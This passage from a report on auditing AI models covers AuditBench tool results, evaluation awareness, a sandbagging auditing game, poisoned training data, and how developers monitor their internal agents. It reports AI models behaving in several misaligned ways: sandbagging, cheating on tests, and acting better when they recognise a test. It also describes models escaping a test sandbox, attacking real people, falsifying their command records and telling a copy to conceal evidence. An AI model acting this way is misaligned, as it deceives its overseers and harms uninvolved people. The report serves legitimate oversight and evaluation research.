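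How much white-box tools helped also depended on how the target model was trained. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with SFT, the rate stayed near 34%. After KTO, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest targets, and no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training recipe best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

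These success rates also can't serve as the detection rate in the formula for a clean scan. Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, and the agent must submit ten guesses each time, so the test cannot measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model or declare a flawed one clean.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

A tool can turn up good evidence without helping the investigating agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that agents underuse their tools. An agent given the one-at-a-time version of raw text completion never used it in two thirds of runs, and in only about 15% of runs did the agent find the behaviours that the batch version reliably revealed.

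Agents also misread what the tools show. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering created false leads because it often produced admissions of faults the models didn't have. The agent saw the normal reply beside the steered one and investigated the difference.

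White-box tools sometimes helped. On a document-trained model that criticises AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. With two of the batch tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

Part of the white-box tools' disadvantage came from how the researchers set them up. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens returned results for a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't apply them to its own conversations. But it could give the batch tools a hint about what to explore. AuditBench also included no gradient search. The results therefore concern these particular versions of the tools, used by a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap.

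Honesty steering reduced this agent's success rate by 13 points, even though extra access can't hurt an auditor who follows the best possible strategy. An audit therefore gets no extra credit for white-box access alone. The credit should depend on which tool the auditor used and how well that tool has worked on models with different kinds of training.

### What "black-box" tools can assume

The best AuditBench tools work through text alone, but they require control over the markers that open each speaker's turn. In prefilling, the auditor puts words after the marker for the model's turn. The auditor can also make the model write a user's message by ending the text just after the marker for the user's turn, as the Microsoft scanner does. In raw text completion, the auditor leaves the markers out.

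A commercial service normally adds the markers itself. If it accepts only complete messages, an auditor cannot use raw text completion or make the model write the user's turn, and the service can also refuse prefilled replies. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their ordinary chat setting as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer. Providers can set different rules for different models and change them later, so an auditor has to check which tools the current interface allows. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use all three tools.

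The hospital's auditor has only a customer account, so the relevant AuditBench figure is 35.5%, unless the vendor's interface allows more access. Quoting 58.0% because the tool is "black-box" would hide an access assumption that accounts for up to 22 percentage points.

That gap comes partly from the use of batches, not just from controlling the format. The same three tools gave no benefit when the agent wrote the prompts one at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a batch version of ordinary chat. An auditor with a customer account could build one, and it might recover some of the difference.

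### When white-box tools add something

Wang and colleagues tested white-box tools on flaws that a medical model might pick up in training. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models, and a judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor could always question the model and read its step-by-step reasoning, and in some trials it also had a white-box tool.

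All three white-box tools helped on the race bias, which was already the easiest to find with questions alone. On the age bias, the hardest to find, steering reduced the average score by 0.21. The biases differed in difficulty largely because the models' written reasoning mentioned some traits more often than others. Among biased answers, it gave the patient's race as a reason 79% of the time, sex 44% and age only 9%.

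In one audit of an age-biased model, a case described a patient taking valproic acid, and the steered reply invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent a whole run on it and never tested age. The auditor's score fell from 3.11 without steering to 1.00. In an audit of a race-biased model, the Jacobian lens, a tool similar to the logit lens, showed "Asians" alongside "dosage" and "smaller". The auditor used these words to identify underdosing, and its score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. This suggests that white-box tools can help refine a suspicion that questioning already supports, but are less dependable for finding what the model never mentions. Every model in the experiment was biased, so the results don't provide a false alarm rate either.

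A method that retrains the target has done better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours and used them to train a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The 53% doesn't match the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues now report for their best tool, possibly because they found an error in the training data for the KTO models, retrained those models and repeated their experiments. The one-point difference between 59% and 58.0% would therefore mean little.

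Using the adapter requires permission to add weights to the target, and a base model from which to make hundreds of training models. *WaXup* (2026), a follow-up, reports that an ordinary adapter quickly memorised its 520 training models, so even that many may be too few. The adapter also works less well on behaviour that was already in the base model. In a test of two behaviours, it reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had planted them after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when they were there from the start, which is the case an auditor faces when given only a finished model.

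Planted behaviours may make white-box tools look better than they are. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose naturally in open models. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

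Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none of them improved the agent's predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. However, the agent could already read the whole conversation, and its task was to predict the effect of an edit, not to find something the model was hiding. The result casts doubt on whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, but doesn't rule it out.

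### Tampering as a test of the worst case

White-box access has a clearer advantage for estimating how much harm a model could do. Che and colleagues compare testing a model by tampering with it to designing a building for several times its expected load.

Their experiment on forgetting hazardous biology covered 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The researchers then tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the models, but the prompt attack recovered more on the other five, so even this cautious estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit on what prompts can achieve. The 65 models are also not fully independent,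 because 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs.

Tampering can also take little training. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight forgetting methods, a single step raised the test score by more than 25 percentage points. The one method that largely resisted fine-tuning had also left the model barely fluent, so a tester who sees no harmful output after tampering must check that the model still works. *TamperBench* (2026), a later test suite for tampering, measures general ability alongside harmfulness.

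Tampering results also helped predict the results of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst outcome from prompts. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering included. In a smaller experiment on models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to outperform prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, so the margin may differ for other models.

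### Models that recognise tests

The strongest argument for internal access concerns models that behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that test recognition affects every black-box result. It asks developers to give outside evaluators the model's full written reasoning, its activations and the right to fine-tune it. If a developer steers its own model to suppress test recognition, the paper argues that outside evaluators should be able to do the same, possibly in an isolated environment. Apollo tests models for the leading companies before release, so it would benefit from this access.

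If a model recognises a share q of test cases, misbehaves at rate r₁ when it does and at rate r₀ when it doesn't, the test measures:

m = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

The rate that matters in real use is r₀, the rate when the model does not recognise a test. If r₀ is 34%, the rate when it does recognise one (r₁) is 7%, and the model recognises half the cases, the test measures 20.5%. An evaluator therefore has to learn both how often the model recognises tests and how much recognising them changes its behaviour.

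In UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports internal signs of test recognition on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't report recognition everywhere. The 26% isn't directly comparable with the 80%, which counts correct identifications of a test rather than internal signs of recognition.

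Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to rule out that it recognized a test. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to write code in a slightly different style when it seemed to be under test. After the researchers removed every mention of testing from its reasoning, a 7-point difference in style remained. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. Probes could still partly distinguish test from non-test cases in both models, which supports Apollo's request for activations.

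There is less evidence on how recognition changes behaviour. Anthropic's internal readings linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is like publishing q in the formula without r₀ or r₁.

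Apollo's own best evidence on behaviour did not require activations. Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment needed more access than a customer account allows, but only to control text, much like prefilling.

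Some evidence is available without access to a model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single task. The method can make a model more suspicious but not less. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line, in which case 34% would understate its cheating in real use.

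Steering might remove that suspicion. According to Apollo, some kinds of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But in AuditBench, steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering's effect on whether a model mentions being tested varies between models, and that strong steering can damage general performance. An evaluator who sees more misbehaviour after steering should therefore check whether steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction has the same effect.

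AuditBench doesn't refute Apollo's argument, though, because it did not train its models to hide their behaviour whenever they recognised a test. The success of black-box tools there is weak evidence about models that do. Apollo's argument gives a specific reason to discount clean results from auditors who had no way to measure or reduce test recognition, but it doesn't show that white-box auditors find more flaws overall.

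Bad behaviour during a test should be discounted less. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a flaw even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

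## Results that assume retraining and known correct answers

A model that recognises a test can fail it on purpose. An evaluator who suspects this sandbagging can retrain the model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. In one experiment, the same testers examined the same models twice, first without permission to retrain them and then with it.

### Password-locked models

The experiment used password-locked models, a kind of model organism that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. These models perform well only when the prompt contains a password. To make one, the researchers trained a capable model to copy a strong model's answers on prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers on prompts without it. The difference between the model's scores with and without the password shows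 how much ability the lock hides.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. One example can't teach a model to program, so a large gain from one suggests the model already had the ability.

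### An auditing game with two levels of access

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether such gains can expose a sandbagging model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

The red team made two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on several tests, and Oak only on hacking puzzles that require software tools. Oak's "password" was an unusual indentation in the description of those tools. The three sound models had harmless oddities meant to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, as did Oak, and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded to 73 billion weights with 300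 layers that did nothing.

A referee enforced the rules. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and no sound model could score more than 5 points below the model it came from on any test in the game. The blue team received the weights, the test results and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be sound. It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to identify the public models behind them. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each sound model at most 50%, and support every accusation with evidence that the referee found clear.

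In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and already had more than black-box access. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and train probes on the models' activations, but it could not use gradients or retrain the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations from a stronger model. Nobody told the team its first-phase results before the second phase.

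### One model right, then two

The table shows the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, with language switching | 91% | 49% |
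| Yew | Sound, with padding | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model sound would have been correct for three. The team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, a different one each time, and its false alarms fell from three to two. The team's percentages are a poor guide to what it believed, because the rules rewarded figures above 90% or below 50%, and Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated to improve its chances.

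Without retraining, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, which looked like those of an ordinary weak model. Its report called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Changing the prompt often raised the scores of sound models as much as Cedar's. Deception probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. The team was most suspicious of Yew because it expected more from a model of that size, even though Yew computed exactly what the reference model did.

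The team fine-tuned models on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. The same technique made the team less suspicious of Maple.

The extra access led the team to replace a correct verdict on Oak with a wrong one. The team ran out of time to set up training on the hacking puzzles, so it trained Oak on other tests. Oak's score on the puzzles did not improve, and the team dropped its accusation.

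The difference between the phases does not isolate the effect of retraining, because in the second phase the team also had more time with models it had already studied and still had its earlier suspicions about them. In a commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom suggest that retraining might have been enough if the team had had more time and other methods had not already misled it.

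### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

Training on one correct demonstration raised both sandbagging models to at least the level they reached with their passwords. For Oak, the researchers ran this test only after the game. The training also improved some sound models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

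A rise in score after training can therefore have three sources:

gain = ability the model was withholding + ability that ordinary prompts had failed to bring out + new learning

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator needs only its score after training, whatever the gain came from. Testing for sandbagging also requires knowing how much of the gain came from ability the model was hiding, but the experiment measures only the total gain. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking puzzles after training but only 13 with its password, so about 22 of the 35 points can't be evidence of the planted sandbagging. A real auditor wouldn't have the password and would see only the 35-point gain.

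Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging, even if they cannot show that it is there. This solves the problem for ability tests, but the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, which a developer would want to know about even after restoring the model's full performance.

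### What the strongest result needed

The blue team needed access to fine-tune the models. The hospital's auditor would have that access only if the vendor offered a training service for the chatbot. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers don't always get it.

The method also needs a correct answer from the same task, and the phrase "a single demonstration" understates this requirement. The blue team trained each model on its transcript many times over and kept the version that scored highest on the test, so it needed a way to grade the whole test. Choosing the best of several versions also tends to exaggerate the gain, for sound models as well as sandbagging ones. The transcript came from a stronger model than any of the five. An auditor examining one of the world's most capable models may have no stronger model to copy from, and would then need human experts to write the demonstrations.

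To judge whether a gain was evidence of sandbagging, the blue team also used a weaker reference model that it knew to be sound. Most auditors could download a weak open model, but they would have to trust that it was sound. The reference model was less useful in this game because the red team had trained both sandbagging models to imitate it, so comparing them with it made Cedar's mistakes look normal. Sound models also differed in which prompts they responded to, so the reference model's gains did not show what gains to expect from the others.

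The claim that training restored full performance depends on the password, which the blue team never had. An auditor who trains a suspect model and sees its score rise from 40% to 60% can't tell whether 60% is the model's limit.

### Tasks where nobody can supply the answer

For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct answer to demonstrate. An auditor could train on answers from a weaker source, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that this recovers less of a model's ability. When they trained locked models on answers from an older model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding examples didn't close the gap. They argue that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

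If people can recognise a good answer but not write one, an auditor can reward the model's better attempts. This often worked for Greenblatt and colleagues, but only if the locked model's attempts were sometimes good enough to reward. It did worse on maths, where the weak model that the locked model imitated almost never solved a problem. A model deliberately hiding its abilities could defeat this method by failing so consistently that the auditor had nothing to reward.

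An auditor could also train the model on a related task that does have correct answers. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which withheld its ability only on the puzzles, hardly improved on them after training on anything else. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even those with different passwords, while training on a subject that had never been locked did little. Because auditors don't know in advance where a model is sandbagging, a lack of improvement after training on a related task could mean that the model is sound or that it is sandbagging only on the task that matters.

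Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had unlocked hidden abilities in earlier studies, but this raised none of the sandbagging models' scores. The success with one demonstration therefore applies mainly to tests with answers that someone can supply and check, and there is little basis for extending it to abilities such as directing a research project.

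### How the choice of models affects each finding

Both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B, and the project had only ten models, including five from a practice game. It also had only one blue team, which could not play again once it knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore say they can't estimate a detection rate.

The red team planted the sandbagging by training the models directly, which probably made it harder to detect. The models did not have to reason about when to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no plan for the blue team to find. In the practice game, one sandbagging model was trained on answers written under instructions to make subtle mistakes. Some of its errors were so obviously deliberate that the blue team caught it by reading transcripts. The failure of transcript reading in the main game is therefore good evidence about what a dishonest developer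 could hide, but weaker evidence about sandbagging that arises by accident.

Direct training may also have made the sandbagging easier to remove, in which case the success of the single demonstration would overstate how well the method works. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model that underperformed in pursuit of some goal might also resist by doing well on anything that looked like training and continuing to sandbag elsewhere.

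The probe results also depend on a restriction on the red team, which could add behaviours that it expected to confuse probes but could not train its models directly against them. An attacker who trained against probes might make them less useful than they were on Cedar.

### Success after the answers were out

After the game, the two teams worked together on methods that the blue team had not used. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so they could recognise a promising result. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to errors and refusals in both sandbagging models. However, when the researchers ran the original Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests, its most active feature concerned refusing unethical requests. A blinded team might have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

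Adding random noise to the weights had a similar problem. On average, a model's best score with noise was 1.09 times its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it performed well. The difference is visible across many tests, but the results overlapped too much to show whether a single model was sandbagging.

Oak's 35-point gain was also measured after the game, but it deserves more trust because the blue team had already settled on the procedure and used it on other models, and a gain that large needs little interpretation. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had been able to train both in time. Four of its five verdicts would then have been correct, with Baobab still wrongly accused. Much of the team's poor result in the second phase may therefore be due to a lack of time rather than a failure of the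 method.

### Later tests of retraining and its substitutes

An auditor who can edit activations may not need to retrain the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a direction in the activations that separates a model's honest answers from its sandbagged ones. Their method sets the activations to the position along this direction that they have when the model answers honestly, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did.

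The method needs no labelled answers and can find the direction from two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples. But for the locked models, Le and colleagues produced the honest examples by supplying the password. An auditor would need another way to get honest answers from the model, and getting them is much of the auditor's goal. The method also failed on models with an added defence that redirects the activations every time the model runs.

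In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) addressed the other difficulty, that training also changes sound models. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a random fraction of the trainable weights. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour should start showing it more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When they trained only 5% of the weights in a small adapter, the level of false claims was 64% of the level with the whole adapter trained. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero.

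The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the public model they were built from, although the researchers had picked those seven partly because their hidden behaviours were clear. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but must already suspect a particular behaviour and have another model or other behaviours for comparison. The auditor also has to find a suitable fraction of weights to train, and the best range differed between behaviours. The model learns nothing if the fraction is too small, while models without the behaviour learn it just as well if the fraction is too large. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

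## Training data, company records and what outside auditors receive

Even an auditor who may retrain a model is examining a finished product. Some safety claims are about what happened during development: what the training rewarded, which documents went into it, how earlier versions behaved, and what the company's own AI agents have done at work. Casper and colleagues would call evidence for these claims outside-the-box evidence, and usually only the developer can supply it.

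### What the training rewarded

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models long tasks such as programming. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each weight w changes by

Δw = η(R − b) · ∂ log P(y | x)/∂w

Here x is the task, y is the attempt, P(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that attempt, R is its score, b is a typical score and η is a small step size. The formula contains no term for whether the attempt was honest, so if a grader gives a high score to a false answer, the model becomes more likely to produce false answers of that kind.

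*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its training monitors on known cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitors reliably caught about 90% of them. In one kind of case they missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the AI grader accepted it. Anthropic also reported a configuration error that made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such an error could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

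An auditor cannot check the claim "training did not reward deception" from outputs alone. Suppose one model was never rewarded for deceiving a grader, while another was and then learned to deceive only when nobody was likely to notice. Both could answer every test question honestly and produce identical transcripts. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research suggesting that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then disappear as the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently.

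Auditors can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to see whether a behaviour became more common. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. To find out why a behaviour became more common, an auditor also needs the training tasks and the rules for scoring them.

A sample of the tasks may be enough. If 2% of them reward cheating, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. The auditor still has to recognise the flaw, and the calculation doesn't hold if the developer picks the sample. A sample is also easier for the developer to share, because this kind of data is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk.

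### Training data as evidence

Access to the training data lets an auditor look for poisoned examples directly instead of guessing the trigger. This would be easy for most of the models in ToxScreen, because a tenth of their training data was poisoned. A real attack could poison a much smaller share. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on.

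Random sampling is a poor way to find a small number of poisoned documents. If a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of a million has only a 22% chance of containing any. A computer can search the whole collection, but somebody has to tell it what to look for. It could flag unusual strings that keep appearing before the same kind of reply, but this would miss a backdoor whose trigger is a subject or an attitude.

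The poisoned data may also be gone by the time the auditor arrives. An outsider who planted text on a web page can restore the page afterwards, and an employee who poisoned a dataset can delete the files once training is over. The developer may also have discarded data for ordinary reasons, such as a copyright complaint. In each case, documents the auditor never sees still affect the model's weights. Using a clean search of the surviving data as evidence about the model therefore assumes that the developer kept everything it trained on.

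### Proving facts about data without revealing it

Cryptographers have proposed ways to close part of this gap without giving outsiders the data. The simplest is a commitment, in which the developer computes a short fingerprint of the dataset with a hash function and publishes it before training. Any later change to the data would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer could not quietly delete a document and present the rest as complete. The fingerprint would not reveal deletions made before it was computed. If the developer fingerprints each document and combines the fingerprints in a tree, it can also reveal one document and prove that it belonged to the committed set, without revealing the others.

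A commitment shows that a dataset has not changed, but it doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset. To address this, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a scheme called proof of training data in 2023. The developer records its data, its code and a series of checkpoints. A verifier then repeats some stretches of the training run and compares the weights from each with the next saved checkpoint. The verifier sees the data for those stretches, but could do the work on the developer's premises.

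Spot checks like these are better at catching large substitutions than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has hidden poisoned documents in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 20 stretches at random has about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten. A 95% chance would require repeating about 260, more than a quarter of the run. Large training runs are also hard to reproduce exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a few extra documents might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

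Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less. They let a developer prove a statement about committed data, such as "no document contains this phrase" or "these weights came from this data and this code", without revealing anything else. The proof takes far more computation than the original calculation. Another proposal is to run the auditor's own search program on sealed hardware that releases only an agreed result. All these methods prove only the statement that somebody chose to test, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not ask for a proof that it is absent.

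### Records of what models do inside the company

Companies also use their most capable models internally, often before release, to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. Evidence about these risks is in agent logs, monitoring records and incident reports.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests involved. Coverage above 99.9% is weak evidence of safety if the dangerous activity is concentrated in the remainder,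 just as a long run of clean prompts is weak evidence that a model has no rare trigger. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. An estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because test environments had reset or stopped early. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from what they had done. An auditor who received every existing record from a company that had altered nothing could therefore still have an incomplete and partly false account.

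A record of "no incidents" means little until the auditor knows what share of activity the monitors cover (c) and what share of the misbehaviour within that activity they catch (d). The chance that k independent attempts at misbehaviour all go unnoticed is (1 − cd)ᵏ. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. If we assume that monitors cover 90% of activity, a single attempt would go unnoticed 53% of the time without the reasoning and 28% with it.

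The developer's own test results need similar checking. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not find severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", but the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who received only the test scores would have had no reason to suspect this.

### A worked case: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

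In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI gave it:

- the final version of the model through an API, an interface for sending prompts from a program
- a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, through the same interface
- the model's full written reasoning
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk

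This is black-box access plus the written reasoning, the extra version and a little outside-the-box information that OpenAI wrote itself. The list includes no activations, training data, earlier checkpoints or monitoring systems. Access varied between evaluators of the same model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage that compared it with pre-release checkpoints.

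METR mainly wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. Its standard measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This was hard to estimate because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

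| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. More access would not have settled which is right, because all three come from the same attempts and differ in whether exploiting a flaw in a test counts as showing the ability the test was meant to measure.

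METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so trusting its conclusion also requires trusting OpenAI's figures.

A second conclusion depended even more on OpenAI. METR was somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because a company able to detect and report cheating would probably also detect something worse. It credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use of the model extensively and with not training the model to make its reasoning look better, but it could not inspect the systems behind either practice. The inference is also weaker for careful misbehaviour than for clumsy misbehaviour, and in one reported incident the model told another copy of itself to conceal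 evidence. The next month's attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the monitoring that no test of the finished model would have revealed.

METR acknowledged that if later models misbehaved less, they might simply have become better at evading the monitors. It called this possibility "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation" because checking it requires deep access to internal systems.

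The terms of publication are another reason to give METR's evaluation less weight. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI's review was for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and readers might never have known if it had done so. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

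### The September pledges

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar three-week review at OpenAI that also found new weaknesses. That review included access to code, internal documents and about a dozen staff.

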